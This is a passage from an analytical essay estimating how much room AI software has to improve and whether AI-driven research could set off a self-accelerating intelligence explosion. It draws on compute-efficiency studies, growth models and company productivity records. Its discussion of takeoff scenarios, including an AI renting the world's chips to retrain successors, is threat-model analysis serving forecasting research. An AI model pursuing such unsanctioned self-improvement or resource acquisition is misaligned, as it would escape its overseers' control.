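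Changing the material makes the most difference to signal delay. The fastest axons carry signals at about 100 metres a second, while wires in a computer carry them more than a million times faster, at roughly half the speed of light. A human brain is about 15 centimetres across. A machine could be 150 kilometres across and a signal would still cross it as quickly, although sending as much information over that distance as a brain does would be expensive. Hofman's limit of a few litres, though informative about what evolution could do with a primate, therefore has almost no bearing on how large an artificial mind could be.

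## Learning experiments: how much room is left in software

Two programs can run on the same chip, with the same energy per operation, and need very different amounts of computation to learn the same skill. The Landauer limit and the noise in an axon therefore don't determine how well a system learns. Evidence on how much learning could improve has to come from comparing machines with people and new algorithms with old ones.

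Some of these comparisons measure data efficiency, and others measure compute efficiency, which is how many FLOP a learner needs. A program that goes over the same thousand examples a million times uses little data but a lot of computation.

### Forethought's 12 orders of magnitude

Forethought, which put AI chips about 6.5 orders of magnitude below the Landauer limit, has a much larger figure for software. It estimates that better software could raise effective compute (computation multiplied by the efficiency of the software that uses it) by about 12 orders of magnitude, or a trillionfold. Forethought looks mainly at the cost of training and reasons as follows:

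1. A person's lifetime of learning takes about 10²⁴ FLOP. A brain would do this much in 32 years at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, the rate that Carlsmith thought would probably be enough to match it.
2. Training GPT-6 would take 10²⁹ FLOP. GPT-6 did not exist when Forethought wrote this in March 2025. The figure assumes that training would grow as much between GPT-4 and GPT-6 as it had between GPT-2 and GPT-4.
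3. If GPT-6's computation were as useful as a person's, GPT-6 would have needed 100,000 times as much of it to learn. That leaves at least 5 orders of magnitude of room.
4. The brain is not the best possible learner either. Better data and better algorithms would add another 4 to 10 orders of magnitude.

The total is 9 to 15, and Forethought takes the midpoint.

The 5 orders of magnitude in the third step depend on a forecast of how much computation companies would use. Outside estimates put the largest training runs of 2025 at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is only 2.7 orders of magnitude more than a lifetime of learning. Using 2.7 instead of 5 lowers the total to between 6.7 and 12.7, with a midpoint of 9.7. GPT-4 took roughly 10²⁵ FLOP by Cannell's estimate, only one order of magnitude more than a lifetime. The figure for a lifetime is also uncertain. Carlsmith's range for the brain, 10¹³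 to 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, implies 10²² to 10²⁶ FLOP over 32 years.

Measured this way, the gap also grows tenfold if a company trains the same kind of model with ten times as much computation, although nobody has learned anything about how good software can get. The comparison makes most sense for an AI that has just matched a person. The first such AI would be far behind the brain's efficiency if it took 10²⁹ FLOP to train, but only a little behind if it took 10²⁵.

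### Guesses about learning better than a brain

Forethought took the 4 to 10 orders of magnitude in the last step from a 2025 paper by Davidson and Houlden, who listed ways to learn more efficiently than a brain and guessed how much each would help. For example, people spend only a small part of their lives on focused academic study, while an AI could spend all its time on it. An AI might also learn from much better material, learn more from each example, and share what it knows with other AIs more easily than people can through language.

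Some of the individual guesses appear in *how quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, an online discussion between Davidson and others about the paper. They are a factor of 3 to 300 for better data quality and 3 to 30 for fundamental improvements to the brain's learning algorithm, or about 1 to 4 orders of magnitude together. Multiplying all the guesses gave 4 to 12 orders of magnitude, and Davidson and Houlden cut the upper end to 10 because they might have counted some gains twice.

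A commenter asked why the algorithm could be only 3 to 30 times better, rather than 300 times or 3 million times, when the known physical limits barely constrain it. Davidson replied that he had asked people with relevant expertise to guess the gains and had others review the results. He called this part of the estimate "especially ungrounded" and agreed that the real uncertainty was much wider than the paper's range. But he still thought the exercise was informative, because the people interviewed might have identified no large improvements, but they identified several.

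It's not surprising that these experts did, since experts who are asked for possible improvements can usually think of some. The estimate of 4 to 10 orders of magnitude summarizes what a few informed people find plausible, and it could easily be wrong by several orders of magnitude in either direction.

Experiments give some support to one item on the list, Forethought's claim that the brain is "severely undertrained", meaning that it has far more connections than a lifetime of experience can make full use of. Cannell infers from how the GPT models improved with size that a network as large as the brain, with about 10¹⁴ connections, should train on about 10¹⁴ words or similar pieces of data. He estimates that a person takes in only about 10¹⁰ in a lifetime. If the brain follows the same trend, a smaller network trained on more data could reach the same skill with less computation.

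Cannell counts the same fact in the brain's favour, because it means the brain learns a lot from little data. Both he and Forethought could be right. An animal can't live ten thousand lifetimes, so it makes sense to use extra computation to learn more from the one it has. An AI that reads thousands of times faster than a person has less need to do this. The brain could therefore be close to the best design for an animal and still use far more computation than an AI would need.

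### Similar solutions

Cannell expects little room for sudden gains in software because evolution and human engineers independently arrived at similar designs. His best evidence is from vision. Artificial networks trained on natural images develop feature detectors in their first layers like those in V1, the first visual area of the cortex. A mathematical theory called sparse coding explains why such detectors suit natural images. People also recognise objects in between 100 milliseconds and a second, only enough time for a dozen to a hundred steps of neural processing. *Brain Efficiency* takes this as a sign that the cortex uses close to the minimum number of steps.

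These are good reasons to think that the finished visual system is efficient, but they don't show that the brain was efficient at learning to see, because two learners can reach the same solution after very different amounts of work. The early visual areas are also the part of the cortex that researchers understand best, and we may not be able to infer much from them about how people learn chemistry.

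Cannell also makes a more theoretical argument. A learner that tests possible models of the world one after another can test only as many as its computation allows. If good models are scattered evenly among the possibilities, its errors should shrink as a power law, with each tenfold increase in computation cutting them by the same proportion. Deep learning already follows such a law, so Cannell concludes that deep learning and the brain both belong to the best broad class of learners. But learners in this class can need enormously different amounts of computation, because following a power law doesn't determine the starting level or the rate of improvement.

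In a footnote to *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*, he does write that he has found potential for "perhaps a few OOM improvement here or there". He thinks that AI developers will need much of that improvement just to build a powerful general AI, so it won't be available afterwards. This is possible, but it depends on how much computation the developers have. With more computation, the first human-level AI can be less efficient, which leaves more room to improve it.

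A commenter asked why an AI couldn't go further in whatever direction Einstein's brain differed from an average one, since Einstein presumably used no more FLOP than anyone else. Cannell replied that fame exaggerates the differences between scientists. About 100 billion people have lived, and he would expect history to include a few people ten times as able as John von Neumann if the human brain could produce them, but he sees none. This is reasonable evidence about brains that grow from ordinary combinations of human genes, though most of those people had no chance to study mathematics. It is much weaker evidence about software that engineers can redesign.

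### Photographs, games and words

*Brain Efficiency* compares how much experience people and machines need for several tasks. The table uses Cannell's 2022 figures, except where it gives a correction.

| Task | Machine's experience | Person's experience | What the count leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming the subject of a photograph | About 100,000 labelled images | About a billion images by age 32, nearly all unlabelled | The machine's repeated passes over its images |
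| Go (AlphaGo) | About 400,000 games | About 40,000 games in a ten-year career | Imagined moves |
| Go (AlphaZero) | 40,000 games according to Cannell, about 4 million when corrected | The same 40,000 | Imagined moves |
| Atari video games (EfficientZero) | 2 hours of play | No figure given | Imagined states of the game |
| Language (GPT-3) | About 100 billion words | 10 billion words according to Cannell, about 0.6 billion at a child's rate | Everything a person sees, hears and does |

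The machines do best with photographs. ImageNet, a standard test, has about a million labelled images. In 2021, systems using only a tenth of the labels, or about 100 for each category, matched a trained person. Cannell estimates that a person would take about 40 hours to look through 100,000 images once. People start with much more visual experience, but the machines, unlike a brain, can apply the same small set of connections to every part of an image, so whatever they learn about one corner carries over to the rest.

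Cannell's AlphaZero figure seems to be a slip. He says the program matched human champions after about 4 million positions, or 40,000 games, which would make it exactly as data-efficient as a professional. But he describes the training as about 100,000 updates of 4,000 positions each, which is 400 million positions. At his rate of 100 positions per game, that is 4 million games, a hundred times as many as a professional plays. The number of different games would be smaller if the program used some positions more than once. The corrected figure also fits better with his later remark that AlphaZero played far more games than any expert.

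Counting only real games also understates how much experience the machines learn from. Before each move, AlphaGo and AlphaZero explore many possible continuations, and they learn from these as well. Cannell estimates that a person imagines at most a tenth as many positions per move, so the brain must learn more from each one. EfficientZero needed only two hours of play to reach human level on Atari games, but it went through a huge number of imagined states.

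Cannell also measures the gap by clock speed. A chip's clock runs about a million times faster than a neuron fires. If the programs learned as much as a brain from each step, they should fit ten years of human practice into about five minutes, but EfficientZero took about two hours and AlphaZero about 30 hours. Part of the difference arises because a chip needs many clock cycles for one step of learning. On the other hand, these programs are tiny compared with a brain, and developers often train them on many chips at once.

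For language, the gap is probably larger than Cannell's figures suggest. He gets 10 billion words by assuming that a person takes in five words a second, day and night, for 64 years. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax learning* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) reports that children hear about 50 million words by the age of five. At that rate, a person would hear about 640 million words in 64 years, and GPT-3 would have trained on about 150 times as many words as a person hears, rather than ten times.

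Cannell takes all this as evidence that the brain is efficient and that engineers can still learn from it. It also means that an AI could match people's abilities long before it matched their data efficiency, and would then still have room to improve. Better data efficiency would help little in Go, where a program can generate any number of games, but much more in fields where a laboratory takes a month to produce each new piece of data.

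### Training on a child's quantity of words

The BabyLM challenge tests data efficiency directly. Since 2023, researchers have competed to train the best language model on no more than 10 million or 100 million words, roughly the amount a child hears. One of the main tests is BLiMP, which contains 67 sets of 1,000 pairs of almost identical sentences. Only one sentence in each pair is grammatical. A model gets a pair right if it gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability, so guessing would score 50 per cent.

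GPT-BERT, the best model that Bazin and colleagues reviewed, scored 81 per cent after training on 10 million words and 86 per cent after 100 million. Individual people score nearly 90 per cent, and their pooled answers score 96 per cent. If every tenfold increase in data kept adding five points, a model would need about 600 million words to reach 90 per cent. Five-year-olds have heard about a twelfth as many words and already handle syntax much as adults do.

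This extrapolation probably makes the models look too good. They can go over their training text up to ten times, so a model with 100 million words may read a billion. They also do much worse on the rarer constructions that linguists consider the real puzzle of how children learn grammar. On a test of these, GPT-2 scored 65 per cent after training on 10 million words. It did hardly better than chance on questions such as those formed by moving a verb to the front of a sentence, and training on 50 million words instead didn't help.

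Children also seem to learn differently from models. Models trained on transcripts of conversations with children scored the same on BLiMP as models trained on an equal amount of Wikipedia. Bazin and colleagues suggest that children may pick up on something the models can't, such as whether the speaker is their caretaker.

BabyLM's rules limit the words and the number of passes but not FLOP, as *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026) points out. The competition therefore doesn't measure how much computation could be saved. Progress in it could come from using more computation on each word, whereas Forethought's 12 orders of magnitude would require using less.

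The results do show that a better way of learning grammar from limited data exists, because children use it. Large language models train on trillions of words, at least 20,000 times as many as a five-year-old has heard. A better algorithm might not be able to cut their training data by that much, because the models also learn law, programming and dozens of languages.

### How fast algorithms have improved

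Comparing new algorithms with old ones gives a more direct measure of compute efficiency. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) reports that in many areas of computer science, better algorithms have helped about as much as doubling computing power every one to two years. In one experiment with programs that solve logic problems, twenty years of better software helped about as much as twenty years of better hardware. Programs from 2019 running on computers from 1999 solved about as many problems as programs from the early 2000s running on computers from 2019.

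For language models, the same study estimated that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance fell 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. That is 4.3 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 2.8 a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) put many tests on a single scale to compare models that had not been run on the same ones. Its estimate of the yearly gain was higher, though broadly consistent with earlier work.

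At 2.8-fold a year, a gain of 12 orders of magnitude would take about 27 years. Davidson and Houlden describe their 4 to 10 orders of magnitude as 4 to 10 years of recent AI progress, which implies a tenfold gain each year. This is much faster than the 2.8-fold gain from algorithms alone, but close to the product of that gain and the growth in computation for notable models, about 4.1-fold a year.

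### Gains that depend on scale

The 22,000-fold figure may also give the wrong idea of where the gains came from. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to reproduce it by experiment. They used a small transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. They replaced one modern component at a time with an older one and measured how much more computation the network needed to reach the same accuracy.

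Most components made less than a twofold difference. Together, the tested changes made the network 7.9 times more efficient than an LSTM, the older design that transformers replaced. Multiplying the separate gains would have predicted a factor of 21.7. Adding published estimates for untested improvements, such as better training data, brought the total to about 76, still nearly 300 times smaller than 22,000.

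Most of the missing gain appeared in experiments that varied the amount of computation. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as the transformer to reach a modest level of accuracy, and 29 times as much to reach a higher one. Extrapolating this trend gives the transformer an advantage of about 77 times at the scale of 2017 training runs and about 350 times at the scale of 2023 runs. Developers also learned to balance the size of a network against the amount of data it trains on, which gave another factor of 3.7 at the 2023 scale. With the smaller improvements, the total gain is about 3,360 times, or 3.5 orders of magnitude. The two changes that depend on scale, the transformer and the better balance of size and data, account for 88 per cent of those orders of magnitude.

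The extrapolation is long, since the largest network in the experiments had 29 million connections and GPT-3 has 175 billion. Gundlach and colleagues warn that LSTMs might have done better with more careful tuning. They ran no experiments on training data, and they left out reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. They cite an estimate that such models were worth a tenfold increase in training computation, although they cost more to run.

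If the result holds, it weakens Cannell's argument from convergence. LSTMs and transformers are both neural networks that learn from examples by adjusting their connections, yet an LSTM may need hundreds of times as much computation as a transformer. Even if evolution and engineers both arrived at neural networks because they are the right approach, the best possible network could still need several orders of magnitude less computation than the ones in use.

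It also weakens the case for a large gain on fixed hardware. Some of the measured progress came from giving existing designs more computation, which increased the advantage they already had. Suppose developers keep building the same type of transformer but train each one with more computation than the last. Their algorithms appear to become about 63 per cent more efficient every year when measured against an LSTM, but don't improve at all when measured against an ordinary transformer. An AI that rewrote its own software without getting more chips would have to find new gains, and an experiment small enough to run quickly might not reveal the best ones.

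The experiments with combined components suggest that Davidson and Houlden may also have overestimated the possible gains. They multiplied separate guesses and trimmed the upper end of the result, but gains can overlap by more than the trimming allows for. In Gundlach and colleagues' experiments, the combined gain was little more than a third of what multiplication predicted.

### Byrnes's compact algorithm

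Steven Byrnes argued in 2025 that a much larger jump is possible. He thinks the human cortex runs a fairly simple learning algorithm that researchers haven't discovered yet and that language models don't use. He cites the brain as evidence that such an algorithm exists. In his view, an AI using it could match people with far less computation than today's models need, and might soon far surpass human ability.

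At the low end of Carlsmith's range for the brain, a lifetime of learning takes 10²² FLOP, which a single H100 chip could do in about four months. At the high end, it takes 10²⁶ FLOP, which would take a million H100s more than a day. If the low figure is right and somebody finds the algorithm, thousands of small groups could afford to train a human-level AI. Cannell's estimate of how far an AI could improve in a week with all the world's chips would then no longer be very reassuring.

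However, the brain doesn't show that its algorithm is simple or easy to find. A newborn's brain has innate structure shaped by hundreds of millions of years of evolution, and it may learn quickly only because of that structure. The human genome holds less than a gigabyte, which limits how much innate structure it can specify. But even a few thousand well-chosen settings could take researchers a very long time to rediscover.

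BabyLM is also some evidence against Byrnes. Its entrants have good reason to look for an algorithm that learns as a child does, and they can use as much computation as they like. After several years, the best models in Bazin and colleagues' review still hadn't matched people. Byrnes could reply that the right algorithm might look ordinary in small experiments, as the transformer's advantage over the LSTM did at first. But a small group would find it much harder to discover an algorithm that needs a huge training run to show its advantage, and that would undermine the most alarming part of his argument.

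Even if Byrnes is right, the brain shows only that learning can be as efficient as it is in people. Any estimate of how much further an AI could go depends on guesses like Davidson and Houlden's.

### Where mathematics sets a limit

For some problems, mathematicians have proved how good an algorithm can be. Any program that sorts a million items by comparing them in pairs needs at least about 18.5 million comparisons in the worst case. Merge sort, which von Neumann devised in 1945, never needs more than about 19 million. Even a superintelligence could reduce that number by at most about 2.5 per cent.

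Learning requires a minimum amount of data. Each bit can rule out at most about half of the remaining possibilities on average, so picking out one of a billion equally likely explanations takes about 30 bits. That is very little data, but an ideal learner that used only that much might have to check all billion explanations. For tasks as broad as scientific research, no known theorem gives a useful minimum for the computation required.

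Past progress doesn't show how much room is left. If algorithms became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, the software of 2012 was at least 4.3 orders of magnitude below the limit, but the software of 2023 could have been two or twenty orders of magnitude below it.

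## Growth models and records: how much gain a runaway process needs

Limits on hardware and software determine how far an AI could improve itself. Whether progress speeds up or slows down before reaching those limits depends on how much each improvement helps the AI find the next one. Economists have a standard model of this for ordinary research, and several groups have adapted it to AI.

### The standard model

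Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, start from a version that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. More research effort makes a technology improve faster, while past progress usually makes it improve more slowly, because researchers find the easy ideas first. If S is the level of AI software and E is the research effort that goes into it, the growth rate is

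g = k × Eᵖ ÷ Sᵝ

where k is a constant. The exponent p measures how much extra effort helps. If p is 1, twice the effort doubles the pace. If researchers duplicate each other's work or queue for the same computers, p is lower. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find.

As long as people do the research, E grows only as fast as companies can hire. Once AI does all of it, software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, so E grows in step with S. Putting S in place of E gives a growth rate proportional to S^(p − β). Progress therefore accelerates if the returns parameter, r = p/β, is greater than 1 and slows down if it is less than 1. r is also the number of times software doubles when cumulative research input doubles, so researchers can estimate it from the history of human research.

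Each doubling of S takes 2^(p(1/r − 1)) times as long as the one before. Suppose r is 1.2 and nothing is lost from working in parallel, so p is 1. Each doubling then takes 0.89 times as long as the last. If software can improve by three orders of magnitude, or ten doublings, it reaches the ceiling after about 6.3 times as long as the first doubling took, improving about three times as fast as at the start. If it can improve by 12 orders of magnitude, or 40 doublings, it reaches the ceiling after about 9.1 first-doubling times, improving about 100 times as fast as at the start. With no ceiling, infinitely many doublings would fit into 9.2 first-doubling times in this model.

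The first ten doublings are identical in all three cases. A ceiling limits how far and how fast the process goes, but doesn't affect whether it starts.

A high ceiling is also of little use if r is too low. With r at 0.8, each doubling takes 19 per cent longer than the last, so ten doublings take about 25 times as long as the first one, and 40 take about 5,400 times as long.

### Falling returns near the ceiling

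That example unrealistically kept r constant until software hit the ceiling, where progress stopped abruptly. In *how quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden assume that r falls by the same amount with every doubling and reaches zero at the ceiling. Applying their rule to the same example changes the results a lot. Times in the table are multiples of the time taken by the first doubling.

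| Room for improvement | Top pace if r stays at 1.2 | Top pace if r falls | Time to a thousandfold gain if r stays at 1.2 | Time if r falls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 orders of magnitude | 3 times the start | 1.2 times | 6.3 | 162 |
| 6 | 10 times | 1.3 times | 6.3 | 9.6 |
| 12 | 100 times | 1.6 times | 6.3 | 7.3 |

If the ceiling is three orders of magnitude above the starting level, r drops below 1 after two doublings, and the tenth doubling takes about 135 times as long as the first. In general, progress stops accelerating once software has covered a fraction 1 − 1/r of the distance to the ceiling, where r is the starting value and distance is measured in orders of magnitude. For r = 1.2 that fraction is one sixth, so progress accelerates for the first half an order of magnitude if the ceiling is three orders away, and for the first two orders if it is 12 away.

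Headroom therefore matters more than the simple model suggests. A distant ceiling helps even if the AI never gets near it, because returns stay high for longer. But the benefit shrinks quickly. Raising the ceiling from three orders of magnitude to six cuts the time to a thousandfold gain by a factor of 17, while raising it from six to twelve cuts the remaining time by less than a quarter.

The steady fall in r is a guess, and Davidson and Houlden say it could easily be wrong in either direction. Returns might hold up until software is within an order of magnitude of the ceiling, or they might collapse much earlier because further progress needs experiments too large for the available chips.

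### Estimating r

Davidson and Houlden's central estimate is also 1.2, and they reach it through a series of adjustments:

1. The best data are on computer vision. Epoch AI found that efficiency doubled about 1.4 times for each doubling of the number of researchers.
2. More efficient training also allows more capable models, which are worth more than extra copies of the old ones. This doubles r to 2.8.
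3. Developers improve models after the main training as well, for example by fine-tuning them. This raises r to about 4.
4. In the past, researchers had more computing power for experiments every year. On fixed hardware they wouldn't, which lowers r to about 3.
5. They would also lose the easy discoveries that each new scale of hardware makes possible, which lowers it to 1.7.
6. Returns will probably have fallen further by the time AI can do the research, which leaves 1.2.

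The upward adjustments nearly triple the original figure, and the downward ones more than reverse that increase. All the adjustments are reasonable but imprecise, and the result is close enough to 1 for any of them to matter. Without the doubling in step 2, the result would be 0.6. Davidson and Houlden use a range from 0.4 to 3.6, which gives about a 60 per cent chance that r is above 1. Epoch's estimates for other kinds of software also fall on both sides of 1, from 0.8 for chess programs to 3.5 for a set of problem solvers.

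Their simulation starts when AI can replace each human researcher at a company with 30 equally capable copies, each thinking 30 times as fast. This is 900 times as much labour, but they expect software to improve only about eight times as fast as before (their range is 2 to 32), because the copies get in each other's way and have to share the same chips for experiments. After running the model many times with different values, they estimate about a 60 per cent chance that software alone would compress at least three years of AI progress into one, and about a 20 per cent chance that it would compress at least ten.

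Most of the speed comes from the initial jump. With every quantity set to its median, including a p of 0.3, their rule gives an eightfold jump followed by a further rise of only about 16 per cent before progress slows. This is fast, but it hardly resembles an explosion that feeds on itself. Compounding adds a lot only when r is well above its median and the ceiling is far away.

The model may also overestimate how much software can improve on fixed chips. Gundlach and colleagues found that the transformer's advantage over older designs grew with the amount of computation. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the problem with an extreme formula, in which capability equals training compute multiplied by either training compute or algorithmic quality, whichever is smaller. Once algorithmic quality matches training compute, better algorithms add nothing until compute grows. Cunningham and colleagues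 also offer a more hopeful explanation for Gundlach's finding. Researchers may have developed algorithms that suit large scales because they expected more computing power every year, and they might find other kinds if computing power stopped growing.

### Cannell's bound on retraining

Better algorithms are of little use until somebody trains a model with them, and training takes a lot of computation. Cannell relied on this in *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* to estimate how far an AI could improve in a week with all the world's chips. From Nvidia's revenue and chip prices, he estimated that there were under a million high-end GPUs in April 2023, enough for about 10²⁶ FLOP a day. He assumed a tenfold increase in computation for each generation, which may be too small, since he noted that the gap between successive GPT models looked more like a hundredfold.

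An AI would find it hard to get all those chips. Cannell estimated that only about a tenth were available to rent, and that renting every flagship GPU would cost more than $1 million an hour. If training across scattered data centres works badly, the useful amount would be 10 to 100 times smaller.

The supply has since grown enormously. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's AI computing capacity grows about 3.3-fold a year. From April 2023 to October 2026, that is a factor of about 65. Cannell's million GPUs become the equivalent of 65 million, which could do about 6 × 10²⁷ FLOP a day, or 4 × 10²⁸ in a week. (This extrapolates from his starting figure and is not a count of chips.)

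If training a human-level AI takes 10²⁶ FLOP, the high end of Cannell's range, a week of all the world's chips now provides enough compute for two further generations instead of none. At the low end, 10²⁴, it provides enough for four instead of two. But Davidson and Houlden assume that the first AI able to automate AI research will take 10²⁸ FLOP to train, in which case a week isn't enough for even one more generation. The bound depends on how the world's supply of chips compares with the size of a single training run, and both have been growing quickly.

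It is a bound on hardware alone, as Cannell acknowledges. If the AI also makes training ten times more efficient, the next generation takes no more compute to train than the last one. Some of the improvement could also go into shortening training runs instead of making models more capable. Davidson and Houlden tested a version of their model in which training time has to halve whenever the pace of progress doubles. In the constant-r example, software then has to double seven times before the pace doubles, instead of six, and a thousandfold gain takes 6.7 times as long as the first doubling, instead of 6.3. In their simulations, the chance of at least three years' progress in one year was almost the same with retraining (57 per cent) as without it (56 per cent). The need to retrain is a much stronger argument against an overnight takeoff than against one that takes a year.

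A commenter on Cannell's post doubted that most improvements would need a full retraining, since developers could fine-tune and combine existing models. Cannell answered that current models can acquire new long-term knowledge only through large training runs. Another commenter expected AI and human researchers to improve software by about two orders of magnitude in 6 to 12 months, and to need better hardware after one to three orders of magnitude. That forecast is compatible with Cannell's bound, though the commenter considered a hundredfold gain in a year "plenty enough to be scary."

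### Thorstad on diminishing returns

In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad argues that proponents of an intelligence explosion have not given nearly enough evidence for the sustained growth they predict. One of his main reasons is that good ideas get harder to find. He cites a finding by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues that doubling the density of transistors on a chip takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

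The finding that ideas get harder to find is well established, but the growth model already includes it as β. An explosion depends on whether research effort grows fast enough to compensate. Research effort on chips grew eighteenfold, or a little over four doublings, in about four decades. Chip density doubled about 20 times over the same period, or about five times for each doubling of effort. If AI researchers could have multiplied in step with chip density, this rate of return would have been high enough for progress to accelerate. The calculation shows that ideas can get much harder to find while r stays well above 1. It doesn't show that an explosion was possible, because chips also need factories and equipment.

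Thorstad also argues that one slow step can hold up a whole process, however much the others improve. This is a stronger objection to a takeoff on fixed chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90 per cent of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments and other work outside the final training runs. A thousand times as many AI researchers would still have to share the same machines. Davidson and Houlden allow for this by setting p at 0.3, but their formula assumes that more thinking can always make up for fewer experiments. If each discovery needs at least one large experiment, p would eventually fall to zero.

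*Exponential AI takeoff is a myth*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, extends the argument about bottlenecks to predict that AI will follow an S-shaped curve and level off within about an order of magnitude of the human level of knowledge. AI has already learned from much of what people have written, and testing new ideas in the real world takes time. The time needed for testing is a good reason to expect slow progress in drug discovery, for example, where an AI would have to wait for clinical trials. This reason applies less to research on AI itself, where experiments run on computers.

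An S-shaped curve also accelerates at first, so the essay's case depends on where the curve levels off. A commenter agreed that the curve is S-shaped but expected its top to be far above human level, and pointed out that people learn from much less data than AI models do. The essay's author replied that the part about algorithms was the weakest, and agreed that there must be huge efficiency gains somewhere.

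Thorstad's last objection is that intelligence may grow much more slowly than hardware. In chess and weather forecasting, exponential growth in computing power has produced only roughly linear gains in performance. But whether a gain is linear depends on the scale. Chess ratings measure the odds of winning on a logarithmic scale, so each 400 points a player gains multiplies their odds against a given opponent by ten. A steady rise in rating is therefore an exponential rise in the odds. Nobody knows which scale best represents a researcher's ability, which is one reason to estimate r from research results instead of test scores.

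### Chalmers and Hutter

The philosopher David Chalmers set out the argument for an intelligence explosion step by step in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010). The argument's central premise, the proportionality thesis, is that an increase in intelligence leads to a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If an AI is 10 per cent more intelligent than its human designers, and each AI can design a successor 10 per cent more intelligent than itself, a long enough series of successors will be far more intelligent than humans.

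The thesis is plausible as a claim about ability, but each successor may also be harder to design than the last. An AI that is 10 per cent better at the work might face a problem that is 20 per cent harder. In the growth model, research ability rises exactly in proportion to software, yet progress still slows if r is below 1. If the gains halve each time, from 10 per cent to 5 to 2.5, even an infinite series of successors would end up only about 21 per cent more intelligent than the original designers. Chalmers accepts that diminishing returns could block the process, so the thesis is best read as a condition that needs testing.

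Marcus Hutter, an AI researcher known for his mathematical theory of intelligence, replied to Chalmers in *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012). He distinguishes an explosion of speed from an explosion of intelligence. If a society of simulated minds and everything around it ran a thousand times faster, its members would notice no change and be no more intelligent, although outsiders would see them do a thousand years of work in one. Hutter also points out that under some formal definitions, intelligence has a maximum.

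His distinction is useful, but people who worry about a takeoff would experience it from outside the simulation. A thousand years of research in one calendar year would be overwhelming even if the researchers were no cleverer than we are. But their experiments would have to speed up too, so the bottleneck applies here as well. The formal maximum is less relevant because it belongs to an ideal agent that no computer could run, so it doesn't show how far above people a real machine could get.

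### Records of AI speeding up AI research

Until recently, these arguments had to rely on human research. Companies now publish figures on how much AI helps their own researchers. Many of these figures come from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, has collected independent evidence. Except for the index in the last row, the table's figures come from the review by Cunningham and colleagues.

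| Record | Finding | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| METR's study of experienced programmers, early 2025 | AI tools made them less productive | Independent experiment |
| METR's survey of technical workers, early 2026 | They thought AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive | Workers' own estimates |
| Anthropic's survey of its staff, 2026 | About a fourfold gain | Workers' own estimates, published by the company |
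| Code merged per Anthropic engineer per day, 2024 to mid-2026 | Rose about eightfold | Company's own count |
| Research decisions by Claude, April 2026 | Better than human researchers' 64% of the time, against 50% for the 2025 models | Company's own test |
| OpenAI's use of AI for coding, first half of 2026 | Its share of research computing grew 100-fold | Company's own count |
| Anthropic's index of AI-led research, August 2026 | Claude led 26% of the work, up from under 1% in February | Company's own index, rated by its own models |

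The trend is clearly upward, but most of these numbers measure activity. Eight times as much code doesn't mean eight times as many discoveries, and the 100-fold rise started from a share that OpenAI did not disclose. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that code review has become the constraint at Anthropic, because people have to check what Claude writes. This is an example of Amdahl's law. If writing code takes 40 per cent of a project's time and AI reduces that to nothing, the project still takes 60 per cent as long as before, so it is only about 1.7 times as fast.

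Anthropic reported in September 2026 that it had seen no sustained doubling in the pace of progress. That fits its index, in which Claude's share of the work is 26 per cent. Even if Claude did that share instantly, the remaining 74 per cent would limit the overall speed-up to about 1.35 times. But the share rose from under 1 per cent to 26 per cent in six months, and if it reached 90 per cent, the same calculation would allow a tenfold speed-up.

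### Whether the feedback is strong enough

Cunningham and colleagues tried to work out how much AI would have to help researchers for progress to sustain its own acceleration. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, which combines many tests into one score. Their estimate has three parts:

1. Algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both been tripling every year, so a 1 per cent increase in effort leads to about a 1 per cent increase in efficiency.
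2. Judging by how ECI rises with training compute, a 1 per cent increase in algorithmic efficiency adds about 0.065 ECI points.
3. The feedback sustains itself if one more ECI point raises research effort by about 15 per cent. That makes algorithms about 15 per cent more efficient, which adds roughly another point.

They then estimated the actual figure. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 ECI points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. At that time, studies hadn't shown that AI clearly benefited engineers. If Anthropic's staff are now four times as productive, each point raised productivity by about 9 per cent. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is too high, and conclude that the feedback is not yet strong enough.

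At 9 per cent, each point of improvement from outside the loop leads to about 0.56 of a further point, which leads to about 0.32 of another, and so on, for a total of about 2.3 points. On these figures, AI already more than doubles the eventual effect of each outside improvement, without setting off a runaway process.

The conclusion is sensitive to how fast algorithms have been improving. Cunningham and colleagues use threefold a year, but they also list other estimates. Gundlach and colleagues' experiments imply about 1.5-fold a year at small scales and 2.5-fold at the largest, while estimates that include improvements after the main training are 3.5-fold and tenfold. Keeping everything else the same, the threshold changes like this:

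| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Research gain needed per ECI point | Is 9% enough? |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | Over 40% | No |
| 2.5-fold | About 18% | No |
| 3-fold | About 15% | No |
| 3.5-fold | About 13% | No |
| 10-fold | About 7% | Yes |

The 9 per cent is also an average over more than a year, during which the tools improved greatly. If the whole fourfold gain came in the last eight of the 16 points, each of those points added about 19 per cent, which is above the central threshold. However, even a fourfold gain in engineers' productivity would increase total research effort less than fourfold, because labour is only one input. The evidence modestly favours the view that the process had not become self-sustaining by September 2026.

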